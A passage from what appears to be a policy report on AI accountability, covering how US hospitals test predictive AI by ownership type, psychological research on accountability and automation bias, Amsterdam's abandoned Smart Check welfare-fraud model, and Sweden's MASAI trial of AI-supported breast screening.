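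Even this comparison is imperfect. Though the association asked the same question about testing in both years, it changed the question about whether a hospital used AI, which affects who counts as a user. The response rate also fell from 58% to 51%, and Huang and colleagues found that the hospitals that didn't respond were more often small, rural and independent. They gave more weight to similar hospitals that did respond, but this can't correct for every difference between the two groups. If the hospitals that didn't respond are also less likely to test than similar ones that did, the true rates are lower.

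The hospitals also reported these answers themselves. In 2024, 15% of hospitals that used models did not know how many had been tested for accuracy, and 21% did not know how many had been tested for bias. Hospitals that reported testing a model did not have to say how they tested it, what they found or whether they fixed any problems.

Adoption has since grown quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI in 2025 and 77% used generative AI, most often to write notes of doctors' conversations with patients. The *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (American Hospital Association, 2025) also asked whether hospitals had tested their generative AI, but Richwine and colleagues analysed only adoption, so we can't tell from their results whether testing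 has kept up.

### Does ownership matter?

Government hospitals used less AI than non-profit ones and were the least likely to test it thoroughly:

| | Government | Non-profit | For-profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used predictive AI in their record systems, 2023–24 | 51% | 83% | 70% |
| Used generative AI in their record systems, 2024 | 17% | 41% | 7% |
| Tested all or most predictive models for accuracy, 2024 | 53% | 72% | 83% |
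| Tested all or most predictive models for bias, 2024 | 43% | 55% | 83% |
| Checked all or most predictive models after launch, 2024 | 48% | 56% | 81% |

The first row is from Huang and colleagues, the second from *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), and the others from the 2024 survey. The last three rows cover only hospitals that used predictive AI.

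The gap in adoption between government and private hospitals shrinks or reverses when researchers allow for other characteristics. Non-profit hospitals were 31 percentage points more likely than government ones to use predictive AI, but Huang and colleagues found that the gap fell to 4.4 points between otherwise similar hospitals. For-profit hospitals were 18 points ahead of government ones before this adjustment and 8.5 points behind after it. Belonging to a larger hospital system made much more difference than ownership, adding almost 27 points, and using the leading supplier of electronic health records added about 21.

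In the 2025 data, Richwine and colleagues found that non-profit hospitals were about 8 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI than similar government hospitals. For-profit hospitals were 5.5 points more likely to use it than similar government hospitals, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Government hospitals may test less because more of them are small, independent or short of money. The testing figures in the table aren't adjusted for these differences, so they don't show that public ownership makes hospitals careless.

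The high for-profit figures also need careful interpretation. Only 222 for-profit hospitals answered the 2024 survey's questions about using predictive AI, and their rates for accuracy, bias and later checks are almost identical. This may mean that a few large chains gave the same answers for all their hospitals. If so, the 83% reflects the policies of a few head offices, though those policies could still be good.

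For-profit owners also differ from one another. *Private equity ownership and artificial intelligence adoption by hospitals* (Friebel, Arnold and colleagues, 2026) used a separate 2024 survey with a stricter definition of adoption. After adjustments, 33% of hospitals owned by private equity firms had fully adopted AI for at least one purpose, compared with 9% of other for-profit hospitals, though the gap was not statistically significant in some checks. The study combined government and non-profit hospitals into one group, at 32%, so it can't show how public hospitals compare.

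### Money, skill and larger systems

Hospitals that belong to a system are more likely both to adopt AI and to test it. In 2024, among hospitals that used AI, 76% of those in a system had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. For bias, the figures were 62% and 31%. A system can pay for one team of specialists and share it among its hospitals, while an independent hospital may have nobody who knows how to run the tests.

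Hospitals were more likely to test their predictive AI models if they had built them themselves or had higher profit margins, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Building and testing a model require similar skills. Paige Nong, who led the 2023 analysis, worried that poorer hospitals were buying products designed for patients very different from their own.

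The Association of Health Care Journalists reported in *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* that some hospitals may skip tests because they underestimate the harm or think the tests aren't required. Hospitals were less likely to test models for billing and outpatient follow-up than models that predict inpatients' risks. But administrative software can also harm patients. Clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco, examined a scheduling tool that predicted who would miss an appointment, partly from ethnicity, financial class and body mass index. The tool booked a second patient into the same slot, so if both came, each got less time with the doctor. The hospital decided instead to offer patients who were likely to miss appointments flexible times, video appointments and help with transport.

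That hospital belongs to a public university, so public ownership needn't prevent careful testing. It also had clinicians who could recognise the problem, and a small county hospital might not. Giving small hospitals access to shared experts would probably help their patients more than extra paperwork would.

### What incident databases can't show

Another approach would be to count the entries in an incident database by who used the AI. No sound count of this kind seems to exist, and a rough one would be misleading. Government and company failures may not be equally likely to become public, and nobody knows how many decisions each sector makes with AI.

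Incidents are also a poor unit of measurement because they vary so much in scale. Robodebt used income averaging to calculate debts for about 433,000 people, while Air Canada's chatbot misled one known passenger, yet each could be recorded as a single incident. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as government. If a county hospital uses a company's software and a private contractor runs it, the failure could reasonably be classed as public or private.

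The databases are still useful for finding out what can go wrong, even if they are incomplete. If a private hospital's sepsis model fails because the hospital changed how it records temperatures, a public hospital with the same model can check for the same fault.

### How to make a matched comparison

A good study would start with one task and preferably one product, such as a sepsis model that many hospitals buy from the same supplier. The American Hospital Association's *2026 AHA Information Technology IT Survey* (2026) should make it easier to find public and private hospitals with the same kind of tool. It asks whether hospitals routinely use particular tools, including ones that detect sepsis, predict falls, and flag bleeding on head scans or collapsed lungs on chest X-rays.

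They would then match each public hospital with private ones of similar size, location, finances, record system and patients. Friebel and colleagues used a similar method, propensity-score matching, to study hospitals owned by private equity firms. This method estimates how likely each hospital is to have a certain type of owner, given its other characteristics, then compares hospitals with similar estimates but different owners.

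For each hospital, the researchers would need to measure:

- How many patients the software assessed.
- How often it missed a sick patient or raised a false alarm. Reviewers should check a random sample of records without knowing who owns the hospital, since complaints would reveal only some of the errors.
- How much harm the errors caused, allowing for how ill the patients already were.
- How long the hospital took to notice and fix a fault, and what it did for the patients affected.
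- How patients fared at similar hospitals without the software, because a hospital that avoids a useful tool can also harm people.

The study might have to be very large. Suppose serious errors affect 1% of patients at private hospitals and 1.1% at public ones, a relative difference close to the 9% in the Clean Air Act study. By the standard formula, researchers would need about 163,000 patients from each sector for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the public rate were 2%, about 2,300 from each would be enough. The real numbers would be higher, because patients at the same hospital share its staff and practices, so their outcomes aren't fully independent.

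Even a comparison of perfectly matched public and private hospitals would show only the effect of ownership, not of accountability. Two public hospitals can face very different scrutiny if one has an active state auditor and the other is rarely inspected. Researchers should therefore record who can question each hospital, how often they do, and what happens afterwards. They could also follow hospitals that change owners, or compare error rates before and after a new kind of inspection begins.

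A new certification for the responsible use of AI might provide some of this evidence. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched it in June 2026, according to HIT Consultant (2026). Researchers could begin to tell whether this outside check makes patients safer by measuring errors at the same hospitals before and after certification, and at similar hospitals that have applied but are still waiting. Comparing certified hospitals with all others would not be enough, because careful hospitals are probably more likely to apply.

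## How being answerable changes a person's judgement

Hospital certification, like other outside checks, can prevent harm only if people who expect scrutiny work more carefully. Psychologists have tested this idea for decades, mostly by comparing people who are told they will have to justify a decision with people who expect no questions. Accountability sometimes makes people more careful, but it can also make them defensive or have no effect.

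### When people think harder

Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, reviewed the research to find out when accountability reduces people's biases and when it makes them worse. According to the two psychologists, people are most likely to think carefully and self-critically if:

- they learn that they will have to justify their decision before they form an opinion
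- they don't know what their audience thinks
- the audience cares about how they reach the decision, and not just about how it turns out
- the audience is well informed
- the audience has a legitimate reason to ask.

Suppose a caseworker has to decide whether a benefit claim is fraudulent. She knows that a senior colleague will pick some of her cases and ask how she decided them, but she doesn't know whether he is strict or lenient. She can't just give the answer he would like, so her safest course is to look for flaws in her reasoning before he does. Tetlock calls this "preemptive self-criticism".

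Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list experiments in which accountability of this kind made people pay more attention to evidence against their views and judge probabilities more accurately. But the conditions for these benefits are hard to meet. Tetlock told Beck (2017) in an interview that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

### When a condition is missing

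The timing of accountability matters because people who have already decided have something to defend. If the caseworker hears about the review only after she has stopped someone's benefit, she may look for reasons why she was right. In some experiments, accountability made people more committed to projects on which they had already wasted money. Robodebt was already running when a senior official withheld legal advice from the Ombudsman. She may have had other motives, but the research would predict this kind of defensiveness.

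People who know what their audience wants can save themselves the effort of thinking by agreeing with it. Tetlock and Mellers wrote about intelligence analysts, who may be tempted to support a politician's mistaken view of the world. The officials who designed Robodebt knew that ministers wanted savings. One possible remedy is a structured debate between people from different parts of an organisation, while its leaders keep their views to themselves. Tetlock thought this was worth investigating, according to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of one of his early papers. Such a debate might have helped the Social Services officials who thought averaging was a terrible idea but didn't tell their colleagues in Human Services.

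A bad argument can easily satisfy an uninformed audience. If staff think an audience has no right to question them, they may put their effort into getting rid of that audience.

By these standards, a regular audit should improve decisions more than a hearing after a scandal. Staff know in advance that an auditor may come, and a good auditor understands their methods and asks about them. At a hearing, the harm has already happened, the politicians have often made their views clear, and the official has a past decision to defend. The hearing may still be necessary to establish what happened and get the victims compensated.

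Companies can meet the same conditions. A bank's validators, for example, may know the subject well, care about the method and question a model's builders before the launch. The psychological findings therefore favour a kind of questioning that both companies and governments can use.

### Fewer errors or different ones

Accountability can also change which mistakes people make without reducing their number. Tetlock and Mellers explain this with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how much evidence they need before acting.

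Suppose 100 of 1,000 benefit claims are fraudulent. Three caseworkers are equally good at telling fraudulent claims from honest ones, but they need different amounts of suspicion before they accuse anyone:

| Caseworker | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Honest people accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Moderate | 84 | 16 | 143 |
| Strict | 98 | 2 | 450 |

(The figures assume that suspicion follows a bell curve for each type of claim, with the two averages two standard deviations apart.)

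The moderate caseworker has a reason to become strict if newspapers attack the agency for missing fraud, and lenient if they later attack it for accusing honest parents. Changing in response to this criticism doesn't make her any better at recognising fraud. For that, she would need better information or a better way of using it.

Dutch politicians similarly demanded tougher enforcement and later condemned its results. Such a reversal can be an improvement, because wrongly taking a family's income may be much worse than missing a small fraud. But a fall in wrongful accusations doesn't show that an agency's judgement has improved unless we also know how much fraud it now misses.

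### Following an automated aid

Psychologists began studying automation bias in aviation, where crews rely heavily on automated equipment. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task. They kept a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Some also had an automated aid that announced when they needed to respond. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

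The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and the students who had it followed an average of 3.92 of them.

Students with the aid still made fewer errors overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. But the rare events that an aid misses could be the most dangerous ones.

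Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, which suggests that making people feel responsible might help. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in another flight simulation and found less automation bias among people they held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, according to *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023). What people have to answer for probably matters a lot, since someone who answers mainly for speed has a reason to skip the checks.

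*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit. Fifty-two students had to identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. The less reliable aid led to more mistakes, except among students who were accountable for their performance.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues got less encouraging results in *Automation Bias*, which tested professional pilots in simulated flights. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, the pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

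The researchers found this second pattern only when they went back over the data. Feeling accountable may have made the pilots careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The experiment may also have added little to the accountability pilots already feel at work. If so, more scrutiny might do more for an agency that nobody has audited than for one that already answers to several bodies.

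Skitka also tried remedies with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person to watch the instruments did not reduce errors. Neither did telling students they must verify the aid's instructions, or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. But students who learned about the specific errors people make with automated aids followed fewer wrong instructions, an average of 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after the normal training. This training did not help them notice events the aid had missed.

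### Telling recruiters that they are responsible

Kupfer and colleagues tested whether feeling responsible would make people check hiring software. Their 93 participants, mostly students, imagined they were recruiters. A dashboard rated ten applicants for each of two jobs, and they had to choose the best five for each job.

The researchers built three mistakes into each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these mistakes only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

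Everyone received basic instructions. One group also read that such systems can make errors and that it was essential to check. Another read that European data protection law obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. The table shows averages, with the last two columns covering the first task:

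| Extra information | People | Felt responsible (1–5) | Detailed pages opened | Correct choices out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 2.64 | 8.3 | 4.10 |
| The system can make errors | 33 | 2.70 | 15.2 | 4.39 |
| You are responsible | 32 | 3.50 | 10.5 | 4.16 |

The message about responsibility made people feel more responsible, but it did not significantly increase their checking. The warning about errors led people to open over 80% more of the detailed pages than the group given only basic instructions. Neither message significantly improved people's choices, although participants who checked more tended to choose better applicants.

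The study was too small to rule out a useful effect of responsibility, which could plausibly have led people to open anywhere from about four fewer to eight more detailed pages. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that responsibility may help only when it concerns the process. This doesn't explain the result very well, because participants had been told to expect questions about their reasoning. It seems more likely that, as the researchers also suggest, even the comparison group felt some responsibility, because people in any experiment expect someone to evaluate them.

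Both this study and Skitka's suggest that people need to know how a system fails. US rules require federal agencies to train the people who operate high-impact AI, and an agency could use that training to show them real mistakes the software has made. This would probably do more good than having them sign a statement that they are responsible for the final decision.

### Dutch civil servants after the benefits scandal

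The best evidence about public officials comes from the Netherlands. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, ran three survey experiments in which participants received advice that conflicted with other evidence. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. The second and third studies also tested whether people were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, such as a prediction that someone from a negatively stereotyped minority was high-risk.

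| Participants | Trusted the algorithm more than the expert? | Followed advice more when it fitted a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | No | Not tested |
| 904 citizens | No | Yes |
| 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

The first result shows only that participants gave the algorithm no more weight than a human expert. They could still have trusted both too much. Skitka's students had no human expert to compare with their aid, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict.

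In the study of 904 citizens, stereotypes affected how people treated advice from both sources. The civil servants showed no such pattern. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made them more aware of discrimination and biased algorithms.

If that is right, a public scandal improved the judgement of officials who may have had nothing to do with it. This would be an important benefit of public accountability that would not show up in a count of scandals. But the civil servants' jobs may also have given them more training than the citizens in treating people equally, or more practice at weighing evidence, so they might have given the same answers before the scandal. After months of news about discrimination, they may also have guessed which answers would look good, and might be less careful with a real claim when busy.

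The researchers could have separated these explanations more easily if they had tested similar civil servants before the scandal. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat designed a follow-up, *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, that isolates accountability better. It randomly makes some participants accountable before they decide, then compares how much stereotypes affect each group. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups could not be due to the participants' jobs or the news.

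### Judging the method or the result

People can be judged on how they made a decision, which is called process accountability, or only on how it turned out, which is called outcome accountability. A caseworker who checks every document properly but approves a claim based on excellent forgeries has done well by the first standard and badly by the second.

Process accountability has often done better in experiments. *What I do or how I do it* (2021) describes one in which people chose jurors for a fictional trial. Those who expected to explain their method used more of the available information, but this made their choices more accurate only when the information was relevant. In another, people watched a job interview and predicted how well the candidates would perform. Those who had to justify their method made more accurate predictions than those who had to justify their results.

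The paper's own studies looked at exploration, which means trying new ways of working instead of refining familiar ones:

- In a survey of 361 employees, about half of them managers, those who felt more accountable for their methods explored more. Accountability for results had no clear relationship with exploration.
- In a laboratory experiment, business students ran a virtual lemonade stand for 20 rounds. A letter from the previous manager gave them a recipe, price and location that had made a reasonable profit. They could keep these or look for something better. The researchers told some students that they would have to justify their strategy, some their profit, some both and some neither.
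- A second survey, of 438 employees, measured exploration separately from the use of familiar methods.

Together, the studies found that process accountability increased exploration and outcome accountability reduced it. Only the laboratory experiment could test cause and effect, and its task, running a lemonade stand, is very different from running a benefits agency. The result still makes sense, because an official who answers only for results has little reason to question or replace a system that hasn't yet caused trouble. If she has to explain why she still uses it, she may discover that it no longer works. But a new system may also be more harmful than the old one.

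Tetlock and Mellers warn that process accountability can turn into a ritual for deflecting questions from outsiders. *What I do or how I do it* adds that people may not bother with self-criticism if there is already an accepted procedure, because following it is an easy way to satisfy the audience. Impact assessments carry this risk. An official who expects to be asked how she knows that a system works has more reason to think than one who expects to be asked whether she completed the form.

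Outcome accountability avoids this problem but creates others. Results depend partly on luck, and people can manipulate them. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company Heinz who earned bonuses only if profits rose every year. The managers changed the timing of shipments and paid early for services to make the growth look steady, which cost the company money. Similarly, an agency judged by the number of successful appeals against its software might find it easier to discourage appeals than to fix the software.

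*Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review of the experiments, also points out gaps in the research that favours judging the process. Judging both process and outcome may work best. *What I do or how I do it* cites a study in which forecasters who answered for both their methods and their accuracy did better than those who answered for only one. An agency could do the same with a fraud detector by asking staff to explain how they tested it, then having outsiders check a random sample of its decisions. Staff would find it harder to fake the explanation if they knew someone would also count the errors.

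### Advisers who can take the blame

People who fear blame may want advice for protection as well as for accuracy. *Managerial advice-taking*, by Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, tested this in an online experiment in which experienced managers had to forecast sales with a recommendation from either a human marketing expert or an AI. The experiment also varied whether the adviser was "blamable", meaning that the manager's superiors thought highly of it. Superiors are more likely to accept a manager's excuse if the manager followed an adviser they respect.

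Managers focused on sharing responsibility with an adviser when they could, and on making an accurate forecast when they couldn't. They preferred to share responsibility with humans rather than AI, but less so if they thought the AI was socially competent. Reputation is an imperfect measure of how easily managers could blame an adviser, since people usually respect an adviser because its advice is good. Some of the managers may therefore have had an honest reason to follow a respected adviser.

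The software in all these experiments was fairly simple or simulated. Today's AI systems can hold a conversation and give persuasive reasons for their recommendations. If social competence makes an adviser easier to blame, managers may be more willing to shift blame onto a modern chatbot than onto older software that only produced risk scores.

Rules that rely on a human reviewer have a serious problem, because agreeing with the software can be safer for the reviewer even when she suspects it is wrong. Suppose a caseworker has to review 200 fraud flags in an eight-hour day, which gives her less than two and a half minutes for each. If she confirms a flag that turns out to be wrong, she can say she followed software her agency had approved. If she dismisses a flag and the claimant turns out to be a fraudster, she alone is responsible for the mistake.

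Her agency may also benefit from this arrangement, because it can tell a claimant who complains that a person made the final decision. The caseworker can blame the software and the agency can blame the caseworker, though nobody has properly examined the claim. A reviewer who is there mainly to take the blame doesn't make the decision any safer.

Paperwork can make this worse. Aschauer and colleagues cite a study in which forecasters made fewer and smaller adjustments to recommended forecasts when they had to explain them in writing. That may be useful if most adjustments are whims. But if an agency requires a written explanation only when a reviewer overrules the software, she has another reason to agree with it. It would be better to ask for explanations in a random sample of all her decisions, including those in which she agreed.

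The agency should also test whether the review catches errors. It could slip 50 flags it knows to be wrong into the caseworker's normal work over several weeks. If she confirms 45 of them, the review catches only 10% of the errors, and the agency should either give her more time and better information or stop counting her as a safeguard.

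## Does accountability lead to better systems or fewer systems?

An official who fears blame may defer to software, but she can also protect herself by never launching any. A careful agency also launches fewer systems, because it rejects the bad ones. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a short list of launches whether an agency was careful or just afraid of blame. They also need to know which systems it rejected and why.

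### A test for rigour

Suppose an agency receives 100 proposals for automated systems. Seventy are sound, meaning they would do more good than harm, and 30 are harmful. The agency could review them in three ways:

| Type of review | Sound systems approved | Harmful systems approved | Share of approved systems that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 63 | 18 | 22% |
| Rigorous | 63 | 3 | 5% |
| Risk-averse | 35 | 10 | 22% |

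Rigorous review stops 15 more harmful systems than lax review without blocking any more sound ones. The risk-averse agency launches far fewer systems than the lax one, but each system it launches is just as likely to be harmful. It could have got the same result by randomly cancelling four in every nine systems that the lax reviewers approved.

Launching few systems therefore doesn't prove that an agency is careful, although it does reduce the total harm. The risk-averse agency launches eight fewer harmful systems than the lax one, but also 28 fewer sound ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a harmful system does, on average, more than 3.5 times as much damage as a sound one does good. This could easily be true of software that takes away people's income, but probably not of software that transcribes meetings.

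Agencies don't know in advance which proposals are sound, and if they reject a system, no one learns how it would have performed. The best evidence is a test that compares the system with what the agency already does, together with a published reason for the decision. Without these, withdrawals are hard to interpret, as with the US federal systems that agencies retired or relabelled around the April 2026 deadline. Systems can pass close scrutiny. Dutch auditors examined nine risky algorithms in 2022, and three passed.

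### The case that governments are too slow

Some people think governments already turn down or delay too many AI systems. Lizka Vaintrob made this case about the US government in *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), written for Forethought, a group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. She noted that private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely to be related to AI as public-sector ones, and that public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. The Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, so civilian agencies were probably further behind than the government as a whole.

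She gave three reasons to worry about this gap:

- A government without AI may be too slow to deal with problems that AI causes.
- Officials with little experience of AI will struggle to oversee the companies that sell it, and those companies could gain political power at the government's expense.
- An agency that puts off using AI may later adopt it in a crisis, with no time to test it properly.

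The last of these is the most relevant to safety, because it means that agencies that are cautious now could act recklessly later. But Vaintrob also warned that hasty adoption could lead to serious failures, and she preferred measures that help with both speed and safety, such as hiring more technical experts.

Her figures are more than a year and a half old, and government use has grown quickly. Civilian agencies disclosed more than twice as many AI uses in 2024 as in 2023, and FedScoop reported that federal disclosures rose another 70% in 2025. Brookings found that adoption had accelerated but was still concentrated in a few large agencies. Gallup found that federal and state employees had rapidly taken up AI over two years, but that the public sector still lagged behind the leading private industries.

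That comparison is a bit unfair to governments, because the leading private industries include technology companies, which would be ahead of almost anyone. The gap can shrink a lot when researchers compare similar organisations, as it did for predictive AI in American hospitals.

It is also unclear how much of the delay comes from accountability. Vaintrob's list of causes includes too few technical staff, slow procurement, outdated computers and burdensome legal requirements. Only one item is about incentives: officials are reluctant to try something new because they risk trouble if it fails and gain little if it works.

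In *Rewiring the state* (2026), the UK House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee examined why digital projects struggle. The main barriers it named were hype, old computer systems, and dependence on a few large and often foreign suppliers. It did not list too much scrutiny among them, and it complained that poor data on digital spending made it hard to hold anyone responsible.

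Britain's state auditor, the National Audit Office, has been more concerned about culture. Its *Risk management in government*, published in November 2026, found that departments had mostly improved their tools and procedures for managing risk. It said they also needed leaders who encourage informed risk-taking and open discussion of concerns. The office's report from a month earlier, *DWP's approach to innovation*, looked at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions to around 23 million people. The auditors praised the department's use of small pilots, but thought it had more to do before staff felt confident about trying new things.

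The department's top official, Peter Schofield, blamed the fear of blame itself. Trendall (2025), in *DWP boss*, reported his evidence to parliament's Public Accounts Committee, in which he said that parliament had to forgive honest failures if it wanted innovation. He remembered the Covid pandemic as a time of remarkable creativity, partly because there was "no culture of blame". (He also mentioned a clear priority and money for technology.)

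Schofield was asking for leniency from the committee that questions him, so he was not a neutral witness. In his example, staff could move fast because everyone agreed that failing to pay people was much worse than paying the wrong person. That was probably the right choice in a pandemic, but the leniency meant accepting more wrong payments.

Forgiveness is sensible when a small trial fails and does little damage, but much less so when the failure is a nationwide launch that nobody tested. A more forgiving parliament would also have benefited the officials behind Robodebt.

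### Bold managers in cautious organisations

Governments may be slow because they employ timid people. *Are Public Managers More Risk Averse* tested this by running the same experiments on public and private managers. Some experiments measured framing effects, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same options are described as gains or losses. For example, a manager might reject a plan that "fails 100 of 1,000 claimants" but accept one that "helps 900 of 1,000". Others measured status quo bias, the tendency to prefer an option just because it is the current one.

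The public managers were no more risk-averse or attached to the status quo than the private ones, and under some conditions they may have been less so. The study also did not confirm earlier findings that people with a strong desire to serve the public avoid risks.

These results count against the idea that cautious people choose government jobs. They are weaker evidence of how the same people behave at work, because participants in these experiments don't have to explain a bad choice to parliament. A manager who takes risks on a questionnaire might be much more careful when her department's reputation is at stake.

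An organisation can also be more cautious than anyone in it. Suppose a proposal needs approval from six offices, such as legal, data protection, security, finance, procurement and the minister's, and each approves 90% of sound proposals. If they decide independently, only 53% of sound proposals get through all six, or about 37 of the 70 in the earlier example. That is almost as few as the risk-averse agency approved.

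Review by six offices will stop most harmful systems if each office is good at spotting a particular kind of harm. But if each office rejects one proposal in ten more or less at random, the approved systems will be no safer than they would have been without review.

Rewards matter as well. If a new system works, the manager who proposed it may get some praise, but if it fails she may have to defend it for years. It is sensible for her to propose less than she would if she were risking her own money and reputation. Some of what looks like caution also has technical causes. Even a department willing to take risks may be unable to connect a modern AI model to a 30-year-old database.

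### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a machine-learning model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports' investigation *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the model worked and what went wrong.

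Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 facts about the applicant, none of which explicitly stated gender or ethnic background. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, call the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. The score alone could not cause a rejection, but an investigation can be very stressful for someone who has done nothing wrong.

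The city took unusual care. It chose a type of model whose workings people can understand, brought in outside academics and consultants, and listed the system in the Dutch government's algorithm register. It also consulted a council of welfare recipients, which sharply criticised the project, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one.

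Even this depended on what the city meant by bias. Lighthouse Reports published results for the original model, which work out like this for every 1,000 applicants in each group:

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 530 | 346 |
| Wrongly flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33% | 40% |

Non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be investigated needlessly. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake, so by that measure the model was unfair to Dutch people. When two groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, a model generally can't treat them equally on every measure at once. The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row because it cared most about sparing people needless investigations.

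To do this, the city retrained the model after reweighting past cases. It gave less weight to cases in which a non-Western applicant had needed investigation and more weight to cases in which one had not. The city did the reverse for Western applicants. This nearly closed the gap between the two groups, but it made the model less fair to full-time parents.

The city then used the new model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. This time the bias was reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, not fewer, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding real problems. The city shelved Smart Check in late November.

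### Was that rigour or waste?

The city abandoned Smart Check, but some of its problems were fixable. More than half of the cases used to train it had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such cases will predict far too many problems. If exactly half the training cases had needed investigation and 7% of real applications did, a score of 0.56 would mean only about a 9% chance of a problem. In that case, the city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.93 for a flag to be more likely right than wrong.

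The caseworkers were also biased, and before the pilot they had wrongly investigated women more often than men. When the city dropped the model, it went back to relying on their judgment. It had been able to measure their biases only because it had built the model.

Even so, the decision looks more like rigour than fear. The city had said what it wanted from the model, and the model did not achieve it in real use. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but the city still would not have known why the bias had reversed. The city had promised in the register to decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for its residents, and it did so. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, had thought the early results vindicated the team's approach, according to a story on the Pulitzer Center's website. The city stopped the project anyway, after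 three months of use, whereas Robodebt ran for more than four years.

The city learned less than it should have from years of work, mostly because of how it designed the pilot. The model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not tell whether caseworkers would have made the same mistakes with that summer's applicants. The city also struggled to reproduce some of its own earlier results when Lighthouse Reports asked for them.

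Public accountability probably helped. The city built the model in a country that had just been through the childcare benefits affair, and it gave journalists its code and documents as soon as they asked, months before the pilot. But accountability to voters, courts and the press didn't lead two other public bodies to run even basic tests. Rotterdam, in the same country, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's benefits agency had never audited its model for bias.

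### Sweden's trial of AI in breast screening

Swedish researchers designed a much better test of AI that helps to read mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast screening. Normally two radiologists read each woman's images. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, software gave the images a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read them. It also marked suspicious areas.

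Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to the usual two readers. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the three sets of results the trial has produced, and the last comes from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026). The main figures are:

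| | With AI | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, which matters because radiologists are in short supply.

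Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one. They were the trial's main outcome because they show what screening missed. If the software had found many harmless tumours but missed dangerous ones, screening could have found more cancers even as patients got worse care.

The researchers had decided in advance that AI would pass if it didn't increase the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI narrowly passed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the fall from 93 cases to 82 as a benefit, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance, and the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

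With about 53,000 women in each group, the AI group had roughly 75 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 64 or so would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early could save lives. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. The trial did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

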